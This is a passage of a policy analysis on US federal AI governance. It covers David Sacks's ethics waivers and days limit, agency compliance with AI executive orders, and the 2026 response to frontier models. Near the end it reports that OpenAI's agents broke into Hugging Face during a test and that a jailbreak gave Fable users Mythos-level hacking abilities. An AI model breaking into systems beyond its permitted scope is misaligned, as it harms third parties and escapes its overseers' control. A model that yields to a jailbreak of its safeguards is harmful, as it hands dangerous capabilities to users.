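Supporters and critics mostly agreed about what Sacks was trying to do. Smith wrote that Sacks's domestic aim on AI was to create a feeling of progress while "doing nothing", by which Smith meant holding off regulation. Someone who believes that early rules would slow the industry and help China can fairly count that as success. But Sacks's record is weak evidence of how well a czar could manage the dangers of frontier models, because Trump did not hire him to do that.

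### How a White House adviser can keep a private job

Sacks could work for the government and for Craft at the same time because he was a special government employee. Congress created this status so that agencies could use outside experts for temporary work without making them give up their careers. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress set out the rules in a letter to Sacks, which the U.S. Senate (2025) published. In outline, the arrangement works like this:

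1. The government appoints someone for temporary duties, expecting them to work no more than 130 days in any period of 365 days.
2. A day counts if the government pays the person for it or if they do more than trivial work. An afternoon of White House meetings uses up one day, and a day spent entirely on private business uses up none.
3. The person may keep an outside job. Private employers can even pay them for time that they spend on government work, which the law forbids for regular federal employees.
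4. The criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies, so the person must stay out of matters that would affect their own investments.
5. A waiver can lift that restriction. The office that appointed the person must consult the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, but it makes the decision itself. It has to find that the investments are not substantial enough to be likely to affect the person's integrity in the job.

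Someone who works two days a week can serve for a year without reaching the 130-day limit, and the person serving mostly does the counting. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, the rules rely on good faith and there is no mechanism for removing someone who overstays. The group is not neutral about Sacks, but the members of Congress also had to ask him who in the White House was counting his days.

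### What the waivers allowed

Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed the crypto waiver on 5 March. The Lever reported that it lifted any conflict of interest over "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In ethics law, that phrase covers measures that affect a whole industry, such as a new regulation, but not a contract or lawsuit involving a specific company. Sacks could therefore help write rules for crypto while owning crypto investments.

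Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. The White House acknowledged that his work could change the value of what remained, but considered the amount too small to influence him. His stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments, though given the size of his fortune they could still be worth a lot. Warren complained that nobody outside government could check the percentage because his financial disclosure form was not public.

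The GENIUS Act shows why this mattered. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers. The Times put that stake at more than $130 million, based on the company's 2023 valuation. BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new law perfectly. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the law contained nothing specifically for BitGo. That may well be true, but the law could still make the company more valuable.

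The AI waiver covered a much longer list and stated that Sacks and Craft were selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The Times found in his filings that he still had 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. Palantir, which sells AI tools to governments and companies, was listed as "software as a service", and 41 companies on the list had AI in their names.

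The White House said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell more than 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict. This is compatible with the Times' count because the White House left out companies that it thought raised no conflict, while the Times included any company that promoted or sold AI. The Times' definition is very broad, since most software companies now advertise some AI feature, and a small stake in one of them is a weak motive to change national policy. But the White House's explanation was not very reassuring either, because it said that many of the software companies did not yet materially use AI in their core business and that many probably would later. The filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales, so outsiders could not tell how much Sacks stood to gain.

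Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks said that selling his investments had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. In her May letter, Warren questioned how involved that office had been in the crypto waiver. According to the waiver, the White House had consulted the office, but the decision was the White House's to make. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before Warrington signed the waiver.

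Wiles did restrain Sacks once. In July 2025 Sacks planned an AI summit in Washington, where Trump would present the action plan, and wanted *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, to run it. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each, which included access to a private reception, according to a proposal the Times saw. Wiles did not want the White House to appear to endorse the podcast and insisted on a second host. Hoffman said that *All-In* lost money on the event and that the reception never took place.

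### Did he run out of days?

In their September letter, Warren and her colleagues tried to work out whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit. If the count starts at the inauguration on 20 January 2025, his 130th calendar day was 29 May and his 130th business day was 25 July. The letter went out on business day 167. A full-time adviser would have reached the limit on those dates, but they do not establish that Sacks had passed it, because he had always said that he would work half the time.

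The White House had already told The San Francisco Standard in July that it counted only the days on which Sacks worked as czar. That follows the ethics office's rule, as long as the count includes a day in California when he spent an hour on White House email. The members of Congress asked about this kind of day and requested a list of every day he had worked. Smith had reported earlier that month that Sacks tracked his days carefully and had some left. A White House colleague told Smith that Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

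He left six months later, after some confusion over whether he would stay. On 25 March 2026, when Trump named the new members of PCAST, a senior White House adviser said that Sacks would keep his duties as czar (Fox Business, *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). The next day Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had "used up that time" (quoted in Institute for Family Studies, *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). An official confirmed his departure to the Daily Signal, which noted that the days he had worked were not consecutive (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026).

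His explanation is plausible. The limit applies to any 365-day period, so by late March 2026 his earliest days in the job no longer counted. To reach 130 days, he must have worked about half of the roughly 250 business days in the previous year, close to the half-time schedule he had announced before he started. But without the list that Warren and her colleagues asked for, outsiders cannot confirm the total or tell whether he had exceeded the limit earlier.

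Sacks stayed on as co-chair of PCAST, alongside Kratsios of OSTP. The council's new members included Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that Sacks expected to make recommendations there on a wider range of technology. Sacks also said he would keep promoting the AI policy framework the White House had released the week before.

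## Can a coordinator get agencies to carry out a plan?

Sacks got one of his quickest results by taking a chief executive into the Oval Office. Most White House work on AI is slower because staff have to write a plan, assign the tasks to dozens of agencies, and then find out whether the agencies did them. Agencies left many of the tasks assigned in 2019 and 2020 undone, or did them without telling the public. They did much better with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but President Trump revoked it before the Commerce Department had finished the order's main rule for frontier developers.

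### The levers, and where they fail

Officials tend to finish a task when they expect the president to ask about it, so a coordinator's access to him matters a great deal. But the president can ask about only a few tasks, and Biden's order alone contained about 150. Access also doesn't help when no department has the legal power a task requires, as in the water utility example.

White House staff can also draft an executive order, which turns a general policy into assignments for named officials. The president can fire most of those officials, so they have a reason to comply. But an order can't appropriate money. A department head who has to recruit AI specialists must pay them from the existing budget, under federal pay scales that top out at around $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute, a think tank founded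 by former Trump officials, says this is a fraction of what even a middling AI specialist earns in industry.

Most orders set deadlines, which at least let the White House see which agencies are late. Agencies rarely face consequences for missing one, and if nobody tracks the deadlines, an agency with more urgent work can let them pass. Some tasks only require an agency to "consider" or "prioritise" something, which makes it hard to tell whether the agency has failed.

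When a task needs several agencies, the coordinator calls a meeting. That can stop two departments from doing the same work and bring a dispute into the open. It works less well when departments send people who can't commit money or staff. The chair also usually can't overrule anyone, as with Biden's White House AI Council.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has the most leverage over agencies. It reviews their budget requests and many of their draft regulations, so they have good reason to take its memoranda on buying and using AI seriously. In some other fields, Congress has also given the coordinator a formal say over agency budgets. But delays at OMB also delay the agencies. A 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance by October 2021 on how agencies should acquire and use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found in December 2023 that OMB still had not issued it, so agencies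 could not write the plans for following it that the law also required. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024, meeting the 150-day deadline in Biden's order after missing the one set by Congress.

The White House or an outside group can also publish a tracker that lists every task and whether the responsible agency has done it. Officials dislike seeing their department marked late, and members of Congress can use the list to ask questions. But somebody independent has to check the entries, because otherwise the tracker records only what agencies claim to have done.

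### Checking the tasks of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute from the first Trump administration. The February 2019 order was about American leadership in AI, and the December 2020 order set principles for the government's own use of AI. The statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020, was meant to help agencies use the technology and hire people who understood it. None of the three dealt with dangerous frontier models, so the study is evidence about how well agencies follow central instructions on AI in general.

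The three Stanford researchers split the texts into separate instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", and left out one task whose deadline had not yet arrived. That gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched government websites and other public sources for evidence on each, and put it in one of three groups:

- implemented, if the agency had produced what the text asked for, even late, or if public evidence strongly suggested that it was doing the work
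- not implemented, if a deadline had passed with no public sign of the result, or if the evidence strongly suggested that nobody had done the task
- unknown, if the agency did not have to report on the task or the public record was unclear

They resolved ambiguous cases in the agencies' favour.

| Law | Requirements checked | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
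| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The study's summary says that the researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. The detailed results are lower than that suggests, at 12 out of 45, or 27%. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 11, but the appendix adds up to 12.)

Agencies did not necessarily ignore the other 73% of the requirements. The researchers could not determine the status of more than half of all the requirements, and agencies may have finished some of those without publicizing it. The researchers also gave every requirement equal weight, so a minor notice counted as much as a government-wide estimate of how many AI workers agencies needed. In the two executive orders, they could verify 7 of the 22 tasks with a deadline and 4 of the 17 without one. Deadlines may have helped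 a little, but a report with a due date is also easier to find than an ongoing effort.

One of the missed tasks came from the 2019 order and a later OMB memorandum, which required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan identifying their legal authority over AI applications. A full set of plans would have given government lawyers a place to start looking when a frontier AI developer refused to delay a dangerous model. The plans were due in May 2021. Eighteen months later, only 5 of the 41 agencies that the researchers examined had published one. The Energy Department had written "None" in every section. A serious answer was possible, since the health department listed 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

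It was also unclear which agencies had to produce a plan. The 2019 order left that decision to the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, the interagency group that OSTP helps to lead, and they did not publish a list. The researchers asked a committee member, got no reply, and had to choose the 41 agencies themselves, so some of the 36 without a plan may not have been required to produce one. The committee could easily have avoided this confusion by telling each agency whether it was covered.

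The 2020 order also required most agencies to publish an inventory of how they used AI. Of 220 agencies, 168 had no inventory, though some of them may not have used AI. Of the 49 agencies that an earlier report had found using AI, 23 had published no inventory. The published inventories also had gaps. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted a face-matching system run by Customs and Border Protection, even though the system had its own public website.

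Publicity seems to have made a difference. After the researchers released an early version of their findings in December 2022, at least eight more agencies, including the Treasury and the Transportation Department, posted an inventory or an explanation. All but one of them were subject to a law that gives OMB extra authority over their financial management. Lawrence and colleagues thought this might reflect White House pressure.

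They mostly blamed the poor results on too few skilled staff, weak leadership and vague instructions, but they did not rule out other explanations. For example, Trump issued the 2020 order after he had lost the election, and agencies may not put much effort into instructions they expect the next president to drop.

Compliance with the statute was no better than with the orders. By late 2022, the responsible offices had met none of the AI in Government Act's four requirements that had deadlines. A legal duty alone does not ensure that work gets done. But this is weak evidence on whether an agency does better than a coordinator, because the Act had only six requirements and some of the missed work belonged to OMB, which is itself part of the Executive Office of the President.

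A fair test would give one agency sole responsibility for a task and have a coordinator spread a similar task across several agencies, with the same money and time. Neither Lawrence and colleagues nor the people who later tracked Biden's order had such a pair to compare. Their results can show that coordination often fell short, but not that a single responsible agency would have done better.

### Who decided that Biden's order was done?

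Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered safety, hiring, immigration, competition, civil rights and much else. According to MeriTalk, it directed 50 federal entities to take nearly 150 actions. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 requirements, while GAO put the total at "over 100". The totals vary because a single sentence in an order can contain several instructions.

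Agencies told the White House when they had finished a task, and the White House published the results in fact sheets. In January 2024, it announced that agencies had completed every action due in the first 90 days. A year after the executive order was signed, the White House said agencies had completed every action due so far on schedule, "more than one hundred in all", Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) reported.

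Stanford researchers, including Lawrence and Ho, checked the White House's claims for the first 180 days of the AI executive order. They counted a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). They marked a task "in progress" if the agency had done part of it, if the extent of progress was unclear, or if the task needed continuing work. The 180-day figures, which Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* breaks down, include the tasks from the first 90 days.

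| Tasks due within | White House said complete | Stanford verified | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 | 11 | 9 |

The success rate depends on whether tasks in progress count. At 90 days, Stanford's researchers reported a rate of 90%, counting both finished tasks and those in progress. In a later summary of the same check, they counted only finished tasks and reported 52%. By 180 days, the rate for finished tasks had risen to 71%.

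In several cases the White House and Stanford were judging different things. The State Department had met one part of its task by starting a pilot programme that let some people renew visas without leaving the country. Stanford marked the task as in progress because the department also had to keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts. The researchers found no evidence beyond the fact sheet that the Transportation Department had set up a working group and asked its advisory committees about AI, as it was supposed to. The Homeland Security Department sensibly withheld its assessments of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical infrastructure, because publishing them could help attackers.

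GAO also checked 13 requirements in the order that set clear expectations for what agencies should have done by March 2024, mostly on managing AI inside government and hiring people who understood it. It found that agencies had fully carried out all 13. That is good evidence that agencies completed those tasks, but clear instructions about the government's own management are probably among the easiest to follow. Stanford last updated the status of each task in June 2024, so its tracker cannot confirm the larger claim the White House made that October.

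Even so, agencies clearly took this order more seriously than the earlier ones. Stanford HAI credited clearer tasks, deadlines and reporting duties, and thought public scrutiny had helped bring in leadership and staff. Congress had also held hearings after the 2022 findings. The rise from 27% to 71% doesn't measure the improvement, though, because the earlier study included tasks with no deadline, while the later figure covers only tasks that were due and that the White House had already said were complete.

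One clear success was the National Science Foundation's pilot of a shared computing and data resource for AI researchers, which it launched on time with 10 other agencies and 25 outside partners. The foundation could use its usual tools because its job is to fund research. Many of the order's other tasks ended in a report, a guideline or a new working group. An agency can produce these on time without making anyone safer, and neither the White House nor Stanford measured safety.

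### One task from start to end: reporting large training runs

The task that mattered most for frontier AI was in section 4.2(a) of the order, which gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require continuing reports from companies developing the most powerful models or planning to. The reports had to cover training plans, safety test results, who held the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and how the companies protected them.

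Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the main threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

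White House staff could write this duty but not enforce it, so they relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defence, with criminal penalties for wilful refusal. The Commerce Department ran surveys of this kind and had the legal authority over private companies that the coordinator needed. Finding an agency with that authority is the step that fails in the water utility example.

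At the 90-day mark, the White House counted the reporting duty as done, but Stanford HAI marked it as in progress. Public statements and news reports showed that Commerce was acting, but the department did not reveal what it had asked for or what companies had told it. Secrecy is reasonable because the reports could include trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the government learned anything useful.

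On 11 September 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have required the reports every quarter. Only 131 days remained until the next inauguration, and the bureau still had to invite and consider comments before it could issue a final rule.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when Commerce had not yet issued the final rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so in principle the new commerce secretary could have kept asking developers for the same information. But the instruction to ask had come from the order, and Trump was reviewing everything agencies had done under it.

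Congress could have avoided this by putting the reporting duty in a statute. The duty would then have remained in force after the election, and officials who stopped collecting the reports would have been breaking the law. An agency with such a duty might still have been just as slow to write the rule, since it would have had to go through the same comment process, and the new president could have told it to delay.

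Even a finished rule would have met only part of the first test of ownership. It would have made developers disclose what they knew, including bad test results, but would not have let Commerce stop a release.

### What remained after the revocation

In October 2024, Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who headed an AI policy group, told Axios that it would not make sense for the next president to discard the agencies' work and start over. Axios noted that agencies would have carried out most of the order by the time a new administration arrived. Some of the work on the government's own use of AI did survive. Under Biden, an OMB memorandum had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and Stanford HAI found in January 2025 that agencies and the White House had taken significant steps towards putting senior people in charge. Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum in April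 2025 but kept the post. Agencies also still had to publish inventories of their AI, because Congress had required this by law in 2022.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 94 central instructions on AI that were in force as of July 2025 and either applied across the government or affected all of it. The count comes from a review of five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. Of the 94, 15 were for OMB and nine for OSTP. The rest included tasks for the Commerce Department and for agencies in general, such as publishing an AI strategy.

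All 94 requirements apply to federal bodies. A few can reach AI companies through government contracts, such as when a department buys a language model, but a developer could avoid those by not selling to the government. The count also does not measure performance, because GAO listed the requirements this time without testing whether agencies had met them.

GAO also identified ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. They include the White House's general science policy bodies, a select committee on AI, a subcommittee that carries out the committee's work, an office that supports the committee, and a working group that coordinates AI research across 32 agencies. There may be a good reason for each group, but GAO mostly describes their work as advising, coordinating and sharing information. A developer with a dangerous test result would have trouble working out which group to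 call.

OMB and OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors, although OSTP answered in writing. In December 2023, GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on how to meet AI requirements that already applied to them. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations between them, and the other 16 had carried out none. Departments can also be slow, even when they have their own budgets and legal duties and an auditor is watching them.

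### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 and said it contained more than 90 federal policy actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan assigned many of them to a lead department, often Commerce or a body within it.

The plan called these entries "recommended policy actions" and, unlike Biden's order, gave agencies no general timetable. GAO took none of its 94 requirements from the plan, but it did count three executive orders that Trump signed the day the plan came out, which turned some of its ideas into instructions. One order gave OMB until 20 November 2025 to issue guidance on buying language models that met the administration's "unbiased AI principles". OMB issued it in December, a few weeks late. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the memorandum adds requirements on transparency, documentation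 and unbiased outputs for generative AI, particularly when agencies buy it. This part of the plan became a rule for agencies less than five months after it was published as a recommendation.

Outsiders can easily confirm that a task is done when it ends in a public memorandum, but for much of the rest they depend on the administration's own account. OSTP led the work on the plan and was supposed to oversee its implementation, so the office best placed to judge progress also has a reason to report success.

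The plan's main recommendation on frontier risk was that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should evaluate the most capable models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, many of unreleased models, though some of that work may have begun before the plan. In June 2026, when it had published only a handful, White House officials told it to stop, so outsiders can confirm little of its work.

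## Who acted on frontier AI while the czar's post was empty in 2026?

Sacks gave up the czar's job on 26 March 2026, and President Trump named nobody else to lead on AI until 4 October, 192 days later. In April Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two newer models, relying on an export law that fitted the case badly. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Several senior officials coordinated parts of the response, sometimes at odds with each other, but only Commerce made a developer withdraw a model.

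The evidence about who held which powers is better than the evidence about who disagreed with whom. The June executive order is public, and a Commerce official answered questions about the export controls at a public hearing. But reporters learned about the disputes inside the administration, and about the testing framework that followed the order, mostly from anonymous sources.

### April: Mythos alarms the Treasury

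Anthropic said that Claude Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. No official had ordered the company to take precautions, but it did not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes.

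Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the first officials to react. He and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about how the model could affect their industry. Testing AI models was not Treasury's job, though it had good reason to worry about banks. Bessent also took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who helped reopen contact with Anthropic, Axios reported.

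Officials had to reopen contact with Anthropic because the Pentagon had fallen out with the company over safety limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the armed forces and organisations working with them from using its products. According to CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* (2026), the government had never done this to an American company before. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court while other officials sought its help.

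Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office Congress created in 2021, handled much of the early coordination. Two people told Axios that his office hosted two meetings around the end of April, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) also reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments.

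Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it. The White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic did not say at the time whether it would contest the government's authority to limit who could use the model.

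### May: two officials and a draft order

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A few days later, staff at CAISI, the department's testing centre, had to take down the web page about the agreements. One person familiar with the matter said nobody told the staff why. A technology industry source described a dispute over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should do the testing.

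Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, the source of both accounts, also covers a more public disagreement. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market until it approves the evidence, so Hassett seemed to be proposing that the government license AI models. Wiles and Sacks quickly played the idea down. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking abilities whatever American companies did, so the government should focus on securing its own systems. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

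Bessent and Cairncross disagreed more privately. In *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), current officials and others who asked for anonymity said that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what. By mid-June the dispute had deepened. Axios' sources said that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said on the record that the two were working closely.

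Both men may have had a point. Cairncross could bring agencies together but could not give orders to Bessent, the treasury secretary. Bessent ran a large department and had the banks' confidence, but no law made him responsible for AI. If neither gave way, Wiles or the president had to decide.

The administration planned to publish an executive order on 21 May at a ceremony with the heads of leading technology companies, but Trump refused to sign it hours before the event. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, he reportedly refused after Sacks raised concerns. CSIS also mentioned objections from other advisers and from technology executives. If BGR's account is right, Sacks had more effect on the order as co-chair of an outside advisory council than the cyber director had from inside the White House.

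Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive change from the May draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its release, and the signed order reduced this to 30.

### How the 2 June order works

The main task in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in the Federal Register (2026), belongs to three bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The order gave them 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with the following steps:

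1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's hacking abilities with classified tests. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting Cairncross, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets.
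4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public can use it. Press reports usually described them as the 30 days before a public release.

A developer can skip the process. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, approval or permit. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, it could warn the developer and the president, but the order would not let it block the release. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a pathogen.

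CSIS doubted the order would change much, because the main developers already let CAISI test their models. It also criticised the order for putting Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws while giving consulting roles to Cairncross's office, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, which have more technical expertise. CSIS thought including Wiles in decisions about frontier models put political judgment ahead of technical skill. But the NSA and CISA share the lead on that part of the order, and they consult Wiles through Cairncross. Commerce, which had the testing agreements and the staff to run the tests, only has to be consulted.

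The order did not take away powers that departments already held by law. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used one of them.

### June: Commerce stops two models

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was a version of the company's most capable model with extra safeguards for public use, and Mythos went only to selected users. Soon afterwards, the government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, which bypassed the safeguards and gave Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

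According to Axios, Amazon's concerns went to Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, would need a licence to use either model, even inside the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relayed a report that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

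Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones at such a scale, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick's export rule therefore ended domestic access too, although it did not formally ban Americans from using the models.

Officials searched for a law they could use, much as in the water utility example, but they found one only after the public already had Fable. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

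Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). This let Commerce act three days after the launch, but it also meant that the official responsible for coordinating cyber policy had no guaranteed say.

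Kessler declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risk itself and that CAISI did this kind of work for Commerce. Commerce has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relied on Amazon's findings.

### Was the order to Anthropic lawful?

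Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the export regulations, concerns items that military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia, might use. The other lets the government impose "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found several problems with applying these provisions to Anthropic.

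The military intelligence rule covers a defined group of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from anywhere, so even a French schoolteacher who used Fable to plan lessons would have lost access. The letter also did not identify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology or its source code. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

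Commerce could counter that access may let a foreign company acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. But the regulations exclude compiled software from their definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This exclusion makes it harder to argue that distillation turns ordinary access into a release.

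In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who in the administration would decide when access could resume.

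A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the controls on 23 June. Commerce withdrew them a week later, so the court may have little reason to rule on them. Harvard Law Review also looked at other laws the government might have used, such as the Treasury's sanctions powers, and found that none clearly supported an order like this one.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

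In the letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models. A regulator might impose similar duties on every developer, but Anthropic accepted these in a private negotiation while its main products were offline, and they did not bind its competitors.

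The government used a softer approach with OpenAI. At the White House's request, the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing his customers. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

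Kessler later made the same point to Congress about developers in general, saying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June order. Developers that want to avoid such limits have reason to treat the process as compulsory, even though they don't know where the classified threshold lies.

Anthropic said on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, with clear rules grounded in technical facts, and that the letter had not met this standard. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine its policies first. Kessler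 doubted that more regulation would mean more security.

### July to September: break-ins and a secret framework

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other organisations during tests. CNN reported that more than 1,200 senior staff at the largest AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, then signed a letter asking the government to create tools for slowing AI development.

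The White House met the leading developers on 4 August to go over the new testing framework. The meeting came a few days after the latest disclosures, but the June order had already set its timetable. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had met the 1 August deadline. The work may not have been quite finished, since people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one to settle details, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

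The White House chose not to publish its framework for testing AI models. The June order made the tests and threshold classified but did not require the rest to be secret. An official told Axios that the government had no obligation to broadcast everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

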